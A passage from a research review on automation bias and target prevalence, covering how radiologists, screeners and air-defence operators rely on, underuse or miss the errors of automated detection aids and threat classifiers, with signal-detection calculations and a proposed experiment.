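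An aid can also be selective, giving an answer only when the evidence is clear enough. Swanson's own experiment compared a binary aid, which answered on every display and was right 84% of the time, with three selective aids, which were right 90%, 94% or 96% of the time when they answered. All four had a d' of 2 and differed only in their criteria. By the standard formulas, the selective aids would answer on about 82%, 62% and 50% of displays. Every aid improved detection, and the selective ones tended to help slightly more. Targets were present on half of the displays, so the results don't show what would happen with rare targets.

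### When a reliable aid fails

Aids that hardly ever fail give people little practice at catching failures. Swanson describes an experiment by Bahner, Huper and Manzey (2008) in which people with a perfect aid followed it without looking at any other information. People whose aid sometimes made mistakes were less complacent. When their aid failed, the people who caught the error were the ones who had looked at other information.

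Seeing an aid fail might therefore prepare operators for a later failure, but it can also make them distrust the aid. Swanson cites a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people who thought they had seen the aid miss a signal stopped trusting it, even though the researchers had told them it would outperform them.

A single failure is difficult to study because each participant contributes only one hit or one miss. Researchers can count how many people catch it, but they can't calculate an individual's d' or criterion. If 10 of 20 people catch it, the 95% interval for the true detection rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

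People may overlook such a failure without being careless. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases and each check takes three seconds, checking every case takes 50 minutes. An operator with other duties may reasonably spend that time on them instead. For the same reason, human monitoring is weak protection against a rare but disastrous failure, unless something other than routine checking draws the operator's attention to it.

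### Aids in the search for rare cancers

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks areas of a medical image that may contain disease. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) tested it in a laboratory search where cancers were either common or rare. Without CAD, people missed a larger share of cancers when they were rare. Correct marks reduced misses, but incorrect marks increased both misses and false alarms. People were especially likely to miss cancers outside the marked area.

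When people had to look for several kinds of mass, Kunar and colleagues found no low-prevalence effect with CAD. An accurate aid may therefore reduce the effect, but it concentrates the remaining misses among targets it hasn't marked. The two-threshold account of search suggests that this happens because a mark draws attention to one place, and a person who has dealt with it may stop before looking elsewhere.

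Showing the marks later can prevent this. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people who first searched without CAD and then saw its marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, Kunar let people choose whether to use CAD, and few did.

AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography* describes a separate experiment with 31 people that supports delaying CAD's output. CAD showed its result in a text box only after the person had selected a suspicious region. This produced a small benefit when targets were rare and none when they were common, and CAD's misses didn't affect people's performance. The delay takes extra time because everyone has to search the whole image before getting help.

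The warning that accompanies an aid can also affect how much people rely on it. In the first experiment of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people that CAD could be wrong had no effect. A stronger message in the next experiment reduced their over-reliance on it, and a further experiment at a lower prevalence found a similar benefit. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a written message beside the mammogram and varied how certain it sounded. The wording affected how well people detected cancer, so an aid can still influence people without marking the image.

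#### Evidence from professional readers

Professionals also miss more cancers when software misses them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study in *Radiology*. The readers' median sensitivity (hit rate) fell from 71% to 39% on cancers that the AI had missed. They looked at fewer places in these images and for less time.

False alerts did less harm than missing marks. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), readers largely rejected incorrect AI marks and kept their specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared. An experienced reader can inspect a false mark and reject it, but when a mark is missing, the reader has to decide without a prompt to keep searching.

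A meeting abstract, *Automation bias in action*, appears to describe the same experiment. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again with AI six weeks later. Everyone used the AI second, so order could have affected the results. But order is unlikely to explain the fall in detection, because remembering a case should have helped readers find its cancer the second time.

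The choice of cases matters more for what the result means in practice. The AI had marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had cleared only six healthy cases, so 14 of the 20 cases it cleared, or 70%, had cancer. In ordinary screening, if 0.5% of women have cancer and an AI marks 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy cases, only about one in 1,800 cleared cases has cancer. A reader who treats an unmarked image as very likely healthy, as is reasonable in ordinary screening, would be wrong about most of the unmarked images in this test.

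The experiment therefore measures the harm when the AI fails, but not the overall effect of using it. If an AI marks 90% of cancers, a fall of 32 percentage points in detection of the other 10% lowers the overall detection rate by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points on the marked cancers would offset that. For the cases in the experiment, the gain would have to be about 17 points.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) did find that AI support improved radiologists' detection accuracy overall. With AI support, they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, which the researchers interpret as more efficient search. The 2026 experiment shows that the same habit is dangerous when the cancer is in an area the AI hasn't marked. Together the two studies extend Kunar and colleagues' laboratory findings to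 experienced readers, although both used selected cases read outside routine screening.

### Why people underuse good aids

The mammography readers searched less when the AI found nothing, which suggests they trusted it too much, but experiments that compare people with an ideal user of an aid often find that people trust the aid too little. Swanson describes a 2002 study by Wiegmann in which an aid was 80% reliable. People who nearly always agreed with it were correct about 80% of the time and did better than people who overruled it more often.

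Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, gave people aids that were 60%, 85% or 96% reliable. The two more reliable aids improved people's performance, but people used less of the available benefit as reliability rose. *Leaving money on the table* reports the same pattern in 127 participants and a larger shortfall when the person's own task was harder, so people fell furthest short of the ideal when they had most reason to depend on the aid.

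People would produce this pattern if they failed to give better evidence more weight. Suppose a person with a d' of 1 gives equal weight to their own judgement and an aid's independent graded rating.

| d' of the aid | d' with equal weights | d' with ideal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 3.16 |

This person performs ideally when the aid is as good as they are. With the best aid, they would do better by copying all its answers. The numbers are only an illustration, because most of these experiments used aids that gave a yes-or-no answer.

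Du and colleagues' results also show that people added less as the aid improved. The less reliable detector was right on 74% of trials by itself, and students using it were right on 84 to 86%. The more reliable detector was right on 90% by itself, and students using it were right on 90 to 91%. Part of this smaller gain is unavoidable, since a better detector leaves fewer errors to correct. The students also had a second task, so checking every photograph wouldn't have been sensible.

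People can trust an automated aid too little and also put too little effort into the task. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) gave people AI predictions in an online fact-checking task. People adjusted their judgements too little in response, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An operator who behaved this way could underweight a classifier's output on the tracks they examined and check the tracks it had cleared too lightly.

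Agarwal and colleagues conclude that in their task the AI should decide the cases where it is confident and pass the uncertain ones to people, along with its prediction. People would then not have to monitor cases they have little reason to examine. In threat detection, however, nobody would be there to catch a hostile track that the classifier had labelled friendly with high confidence.

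## What this predicts for operators of threat classifiers

The experiments described so far suggest five predictions about the errors a person will make when checking the classifier's labels. None of those experiments changed the mix of tracks while trained operators worked with a threat classifier, so each prediction is graded by the evidence for it. A prediction is "directly tested" if an experiment measured the predicted outcome in people telling threats from non-threats, "supported by analogy" if the effect appeared in some other task, and "untested" if the prediction rests on reasoning alone.

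| Prediction | Grade | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operators who train on mostly hostile tracks wrongly confirm alerts when the sky is mostly friendly | Supported by analogy | Students playing firefighters, who kept removing harmless cylinders |
| Long quiet watches raise misses | Supported by analogy | Searches for rare tools, weapons and cancers |
| They raise misses less when operators get no feedback | Untested in operators who know that threats are rare | Dots, skin lesions and blood cells |
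| Operators miss a rare type of threat even when threats in general are common | Supported by analogy | A baggage-screening game, and searches for two targets at once |
| Operators catch a smaller share of a better classifier's errors | Supported by analogy | Students checking drone photographs with a detector |
| Error rates measured at one mix don't hold at another | Directly tested, but without a classifier | Friend-or-foe shooting |

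### Training on hostile tracks, then watching a friendly sky

The first prediction assumes that crews train on a mix heavy in hostile tracks. Greitzer and Andrews (2009), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, say that the military trains people on threat scenarios, but they give no figures for the mix. They argue that such scenarios teach people to expect familiar threats, and they want more surprises. But if the surprises are also threats, the share of friendly tracks could stay as low as before.

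*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) describes software that ranks aircraft by the danger they pose to defended sites, but it considers only enemy aircraft. An operator who practised with such a system only on enemy tracks would not learn what a friendly aircraft near the top of the list looks like.

The 10,000-track example gives the numbers for a calculation. In training, 60% of tracks are hostile, so 5,700 of the classifier's 5,900 alerts are true. On the quiet watch 1% are hostile, and only 95 of 590 alerts are true. Suppose the operator has d' = 1.5 and wants the fewest errors in total. The ideal criterion for alerts is then

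in training: c = ln(200/5,700)/1.5 = −2.23

on the quiet watch: c = ln(495/95)/1.5 = 1.10

The table shows what happens on the quiet watch when operators arrive with different criteria. "Half the training shift" describes someone who moved only halfway from a neutral criterion to the ideal one during training, as people often do, and then stayed there.

| Criterion on the quiet watch | c | True alerts confirmed | False alerts confirmed | Share of confirmed alerts that are hostile |
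|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the quiet watch | 1.10 | 34 of 95 | 16 of 495 | 68% |
| Neutral | 0 | 73 of 95 | 112 of 495 | 40% |
| Half the training shift | −1.12 | 92 of 95 | 318 of 495 | 22% |
| The full training shift | −2.23 | 95 of 95 | 461 of 495 | 17% |

With full carry-over, the operator's confirmation raises the chance that an alert is a hostile track only from 16% to 17%. A commander who took part in the same training would have seen 97% of confirmed alerts there turn out to be hostile.

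Even the ideal operator rejects 61 of the 95 true alerts, because at d' = 1.5 the evidence is usually too weak to outweigh odds of five to one against an alert being true.

These figures assume that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal spread, that the operator is equally good at telling tracks apart in training and on watch, and that the classifier's error rates stay the same. They also assume that, among tracks of the same true class, the operator's judgement is statistically independent of the classifier's. If the friendly tracks that fool the classifier tend to fool the operator too, d' among the alerts will be lower than 1.5. At d' = 1, an operator who carried over the ideal training criterion would confirm 494 of the 495 false alerts.

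#### What different costs would change

The calculation weights both kinds of error equally, which few commanders would accept. If missing a hostile track were about 150 times as serious as wrongly confirming a friendly one as hostile, the operator would be right to keep the criterion at −2.23 during the quiet watch.

If wrongly confirming a friendly track were ten times as serious as missing a hostile one, the ideal criterion for the quiet watch would rise to 2.64. The operator would then confirm only about 3 of the 95 true alerts and almost no false ones. But an operator who had trained with the same weighting of the two errors in mind would start the watch with a criterion of −0.70 and wrongly confirm about 237 friendly tracks.

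Changing the cost ratio therefore moves both ideal criteria but leaves them 3.33 apart, as long as the ratio is the same in training and on the quiet watch. It may well differ, because wrongly confirming a friendly track in a simulator kills nobody, while missing a simulated attacker means failing the exercise. Training could therefore encourage an even more liberal criterion than the mix alone would.

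#### How long the carry-over lasts

The figure of 461 wrong confirmations assumes that the operator learns nothing from 590 alerts. Ishibashi and colleagues' data suggested that people who get immediate feedback average target frequency over roughly the last 60 cases. Suppose the operator does the same with alerts, learns the truth about each one, and always sets the criterion that suits the current average. They would wrongly confirm about 17 of the first 50 false alerts and about 30 of all 495. An operator who starts with the right criterion would wrongly confirm 16 of the 495.

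Over a whole watch, how long the carry-over lasts matters more than how large it is at first. An operator who never learns which alerts were false might keep the old criterion much longer. Even if the operator learns quickly, the errors cluster at the start of the watch, and wrongly confirming one airliner as a threat would be enough to cause a disaster.

Tai and colleagues' firefighting experiment is the best support for this prediction, but the calculation assumes a much larger change in the mix than the experiment made. A crew used to alerts that are nearly always true would suddenly find that five in six were false. Cazares warns that operators in that position may start to ignore the system, an opposite effect that the calculation leaves out. The same crew could be too quick to confirm alerts at the start of its first quiet week and too slow by the end.

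### Deciding whether to shoot

Wilson, Head and colleagues (2015) varied the share of foes in *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task*, but no friend-or-foe study described here trained people at one mix of friends and foes and tested them at another. In the paper's first experiment, students carrying an infrared gun cleared nine zones on one floor of a building, four times in each condition. A person in each zone aimed a gun at them, and anyone wearing a hat was a foe.

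In the second experiment, students stood still while someone in a balaclava stepped into a doorway for a second and a half, once every four seconds. Friends wore a cap forwards and foes wore it backwards. The same students also did a computer version in which they pulled the trigger for some digits and held fire for others. Nobody received feedback until the end.

| Task | Share of foes | Friends shot | Foes not shot |
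|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing rooms (7 students) | 11% | 3.6% | 0% |
| | 50% | 4.8% | 0% |
| | 89% | 23.5% | 0% |
| Doorway (13 students) | 11% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| | 89% | 32.7% | 0.6% |
| Digits on a screen (same 13) | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| | 89% | 55.4% | 0.4% |

In all three tasks, students were far more likely to shoot friends when foes were frequent. The 23.5% figure is imprecise because each student encountered only four friends in that condition and individuals varied widely. In the doorway task, each student encountered about 20 friends at the same ratio of friends to foes, and the result was similar.

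The students got no feedback, which makes these results more relevant to a watch. People judging dots without feedback became stricter about what counted as blue when blue dots were common, but these students became readier to shoot when foes were common. A hat or a reversed cap is a clear standard, so students could easily tell that most of the people they met were foes. This fits Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe's suggestion that a clear standard matters.

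A criterion shift explains only part of the pattern. The group averages in the doorway task give a c of about 0 with few foes and −1.0 with many, but d' also fell, from about 4.5 to 3.0. If the criterion alone had moved that far, failures to shoot foes should have almost disappeared, but they fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Haste, which makes every judgement less accurate, or occasional lapses of attention might account for the remaining failures.

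Wilson and colleagues favour haste as the explanation for shooting friends. They think repeated firing builds up a prepared movement that is hard to stop when a friend appears. Students fired after an average of 1,111 milliseconds when foes were common, compared with 1,248 when they were less common, and those who fired faster tended to shoot more friends (r = −0.64). In *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task*, Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) tested 30 people with four different proportions of cases requiring a response, between 50% and 95%. As the proportion rose, people reacted faster and made more wrong responses.

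Fleck and Mitroff argue that people press "absent" out of habit when targets are rare, and operators may likewise confirm targets out of habit when they are common. If habit caused wrong confirmations at a console, a supervisor could prevent many of them by requiring a second, different action before a confirmation took effect. That wouldn't help an operator who had wrongly judged the track to be hostile. The shooting experiments can't separate the two causes because participants couldn't take back a shot.

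The students had little or no experience with firearms and practised briefly. They did the conditions in varying orders, so the averages can't show whether one mix affected performance on the next.

#### Error rates that don't transfer

The doorway task directly tests the last of the five predictions. When 11% of people were foes, these students shot friends 1.2% of the time. A tester who assumed the same rate would hold when 89% were foes would have underestimated it by a factor of 27.

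Testing an operator and a classifier together may instead overstate how many hostile tracks they will find on a quiet watch. If half of the test tracks are hostile, 95% of the classifier's alerts are true. The operator with d' = 1.5 then has an ideal criterion of −1.96, and the pair finds about 95% of the hostile tracks. On the quiet watch, where 1% of tracks are hostile, the ideal operator confirms so few alerts that the pair finds only about 34%. If the operator made only half of each ideal shift, the pair's detection rate would still fall from 91% to 55%.

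The operator's eyesight and the classifier were the same in the test and on the watch. Even so, certifying that the team detects 95% of threats, as it did in the test, would badly overstate its detection rate in the quiet sector. These percentages assume that the operator treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. An operator who gave misses more weight would confirm more of the true alerts in both the test and the quiet sector.

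### Quiet watches, unfamiliar threats and better classifiers

Laboratory searches give strong evidence that people miss more targets when targets are rare, but there is little evidence from tasks resembling a radar watch. In *Predictors of Human Efficiency in Radar Detection Tasks*, Fox, Stephenson and colleagues built a simplified display modelled on the Aegis naval combat system. People tracked two, four or six hostile contacts, either alone or among hundreds of friendly ones. In one task, a hostile contact vanished for one to four seconds about every half minute to simulate radar jamming, and people had to press a pedal when this happened.

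Averaged across conditions, people noticed 96.3% of these events when friendly contacts were absent and 79.7% when they were present. The conditions with friendly contacts always came last, so practice should have improved detection in them. The drop is poor evidence of a prevalence effect, even though hostile contacts made up less than 1% of the display when friendly contacts were present. The hundreds of extra symbols also cluttered the display, and the event people had to detect was equally frequent with and without friendly contacts. The hostile contacts were large, red and fast, so people hardly had to judge which ones were hostile.

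In the same experiment, people noticed 96.5% of the events when they had two hostile contacts to track and 78.3% when they had six. A battle makes hostile tracks common, which should reduce misses, but it also gives the operator more of them to follow at once. A supervisor therefore can't count on operators missing less during a battle.

The experiments were also much shorter than an operator's watch. Fox and colleagues' conditions lasted 13 minutes each, and Chan and Chan's monitoring sessions lasted at most 15. Over a longer period, fatigue, boredom and an increasingly strict criterion would all add misses, but only the stricter criterion should also reduce false alarms. Recording misses and false alarms hour by hour could therefore help to tell these causes apart.

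A lack of feedback may keep an operator who is new to the sector, and doesn't know how common threats are there, from becoming stricter about calling something a threat. It may do little for a peacetime crew, which already knows that almost nobody attacks.

#### One rare type among many threats

Third, in a battle where hostile tracks are common but one type, say a new drone, is rare, the high overall share of threats should do little to keep the operator from missing the drone. Players of the baggage-screening game missed most of the rarest items although they found the common ones, and Becker and colleagues' probes for one target didn't help students find another.

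The classifier may make this worse by leaving a larger share of the rare type than of other hostile types among the unflagged tracks, where the operator expects no threats. Suppose 60 of the battle's 6,000 hostile tracks are the new drone, and the classifier flags only 60% of those, against 95% of the rest. The drones are 1% of all hostile tracks but about 7% of the hostile tracks it fails to flag (24 of 321). The 60% figure is invented for the example, but Pesenti and colleagues' results make the lower detection rate plausible.

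This problem might not arise for a drone that looks like a common threat in most respects. Experience with the common types would help the operator detect it, just as knowing one model of pistol would help a screener detect another.

#### A better classifier can let more friendly tracks through

In a battle, the fourth prediction holds even for an ideal operator, who catches a smaller share of false alerts when they become rarer. It also holds on a quiet watch, where the result is less expected. If the quiet sector's classifier is replaced with one that flags 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of the others, the new classifier produces 99 true alerts and 99 false ones. Half of all alerts are then hostile, so the ideal criterion falls from 1.10 to 0.

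| Classifier on the quiet watch | False alerts | Caught by the operator | Wrongly confirmed | Hostile tracks confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 95% of hostile tracks, 5% of others | 495 | 97% | 16 | 34 of 100 |
| Flags 99% of hostile tracks, 1% of others | 99 | 77% | 22 | 77 of 100 |

Although the better classifier makes a fifth as many false alerts, it raises the number of friendly tracks wrongly confirmed as hostile from 16 to 22. The operator is right to trust it more, and the team confirms more than twice as many hostile tracks. But a commander who mainly wants to protect friendly aircraft would also need to instruct the crew to demand more evidence.

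Real operators may check alerts less often as well as shift their criterion. In Du and colleagues' experiment, students accepted more alerts without opening the photographs when the detector was more reliable, and they couldn't catch a false alert without looking. Du and colleagues didn't report what share of the detector's errors students caught, so the experiment isn't quite a direct test.

### Reasons to doubt the predictions

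#### Reading symbols isn't visual search

Most experiments on prevalence ask people to find something in a cluttered picture. An operator who receives an alert already knows where to look, and judges the track from its speed, height, route and transponder reply. The quitting threshold matters less here, so fewer misses should come from stopping a search too soon. An operator who has to look through several readings can still miss a threat by stopping after the first reassuring one.

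People shifted their criterion, however, even when they judged single dots, lesions and blood cells, with nothing to search for. Such a shift requires ambiguous evidence, and symbols can be ambiguous too. Elliott and Borden (1999), in *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems (II)*, describe an air-threat task with nine coded readings, including transponder reply, speed, altitude and distance from known airways, and seven possible answers, from "ignore" to "defend". Even software that chose the most informative readings in the best order picked the right answer only 56% of the time. But its typical error was small, and it would seldom if ever have confused the most dangerous tracks with the friendliest, so a plain choice between hostile and friendly would be easier.

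*Decision rules for pictorial threat classification* (Bryant, 2009) compared written cues with pictures. People learned to classify targets as friend or foe from cues that were only sometimes right. Some relied on the single best cue, while others combined several, and the format made no significant difference to which strategy they used. This weakens the idea that symbols make people think in a wholly different way, although the study did not examine how people respond to base rates.

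#### Crews know what is at stake

An operator who fears killing a friendly crew won't treat confirming a threat like pressing a key in a student experiment. *Who Goes There*, a 1993 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes fear of friendly fire as a constraint on combat tactics. High stakes should move the criterion, but they don't by themselves remove the difference between a criterion learned in training and one that suits the watch, as the calculation with different penalties for errors shows.

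Experience may not remove it either. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* summarises simulator research with Patriot missile crews. Experienced officers could reach different conclusions from the same information when it arrived in a different order, because the earlier information changed how they interpreted what came later. This shows that context can sway trained air-defence crews, and a mostly hostile exercise is a kind of context. However, the research Adelman summarises concerns the order of evidence within a case, not the mix of cases.

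Greitzer and Andrews describe a pilot who hears that only enemy forces are north of a river and fires too early at the first target there. They expect stress to make such errors worse, because people under stress take in less information and may start to look for reasons to fire. They present these ideas as a research agenda and leave open whether better training reduces the bias. Tai and colleagues found no effect of stress on carry-over, but their students weren't very stressed.

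#### Rules of engagement stand between a label and a shot

After an operator confirms an alert, rules of engagement may still require a second source of identification or a commander's approval before anyone fires. If an independent second check clears nine out of ten friendly tracks, the 461 wrong confirmations under full carry-over fall to 46, and the ideal operator's 16 to fewer than two. The check prevents most of the harm, but the crew with the wrong criterion still sends through about 29 times as many friendly tracks as the ideal operator.

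The main weakness of a second check is that it may not be independent of the first. The second checker sees a track that an operator has confirmed as hostile, and in training such labels were right 97% of the time. If the checker has learned to trust those labels, they will have the same expectation as the first operator. Requiring a specific piece of evidence, such as a failed transponder challenge, reduces this problem more than requiring another opinion, because nobody has to weigh the evidence against a base rate.

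#### There are only seconds to decide

These calculations apply even when an operator has only five seconds to decide, because they describe behaviour, and people shift their criterion without computing anything. A short deadline should even strengthen the effect, because less time means less evidence, which lowers d', and the ideal criterion depends more on prevalence when d' is low. An operator whose d' fell from 1.5 to 0.75 would have an ideal criterion of 2.2 on the quiet watch and should confirm only about 3 of the 95 true alerts.

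The shooting experiments consistently show that responding faster leads to more shots at friends when foes are common. The evidence on mental workload is mixed. *Real life does not always get in the way* (Edgar, 2020) describes a friendly-fire task in which extra mental load made people worse at shooting the right targets but didn't increase shots at friends. In an earlier experiment by Head and Helton, the same kind of load increased wrong responses. A busy operator may therefore miss threats or mistake friends for threats, and the mix of friendly and hostile tracks is only one influence on these errors.

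Individual accidents can't show whether the predictions or the objections are right, because nobody can calculate a criterion from one case. In one such accident, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F from its own carrier group, which the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies (2026) attributes to misidentification.

### A test that could decide

Testing the first prediction requires an experiment that varies the share of hostile tracks independently in training and at test. Operators would train with either 60% or 2% hostile tracks, then stand a simulated watch with either 60% or 2%. During the watch, half of each group would learn after every track whether it was hostile, and the other half wouldn't. The experimenters should report d' and c for each of the eight conditions.

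The experiment needs all the cells. Comparing the two training groups on the 2% watch shows whether a hostile-heavy drill produces wrong confirmations. Comparing them on the 60% watch shows whether crews used to quiet skies miss attackers when a war begins, which the firefighting experiment couldn't show. If the groups differ in d' as well as in criterion, one group has learned to recognise the tracks better. To make that less likely, everyone should study equal numbers of labelled hostile and friendly tracks before practising at their assigned mix.

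Rare targets make the experiment expensive. To see 50 hostile tracks at 2% prevalence, an operator has to judge 2,500 tracks, which takes nearly three hours at the doorway task's pace of one every four seconds. If the operator detects 70% of them, the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) = 0.065

or about 6.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 57% to 83%. The criterion is easier to pin down. With a false alarm rate of 10%, its standard error for the same operator is only about 0.1, because the 2,450 friendly tracks measure false alarms precisely. A carry-over of even half a unit would stand out clearly.

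Carry-over may fade within the first hundred tracks, though, and only about two of those are hostile, which is too few to estimate an individual operator's hit rate. The experimenters would have to follow false alarms, which each operator has nearly a hundred chances to make, and pool hits across many operators. With twenty operators in each cell, each cell would have about 40 hostile tracks from this early period. The analysis would then need a statistical model that allows each operator a different criterion, because simple pooling would underestimate d'.

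Adding the classifier shortens part of the test. If an operator judges only alerts, and 16% of alerts are hostile, seeing 50 hostile cases takes about 310 alerts. Testing operators on the unflagged tracks is impractical. Only five in 9,410 are hostile, so an operator would have to examine about 94,000 to see 50, and inserting more hostile tracks would change the mix the test was meant to study.

Three additions to the experiment would test the other predictions. Running two classifiers of different accuracy would show what share of each one's errors operators catch. Including one hostile type that appears only a few times in the whole watch would show how well operators detect unfamiliar threats, if the experimenters pooled data from enough operators. Adding a key that lets operators withdraw a confirmation within a second or two, and recording both answers, would distinguish pressing "confirm"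 out of habit from believing that the track is hostile.
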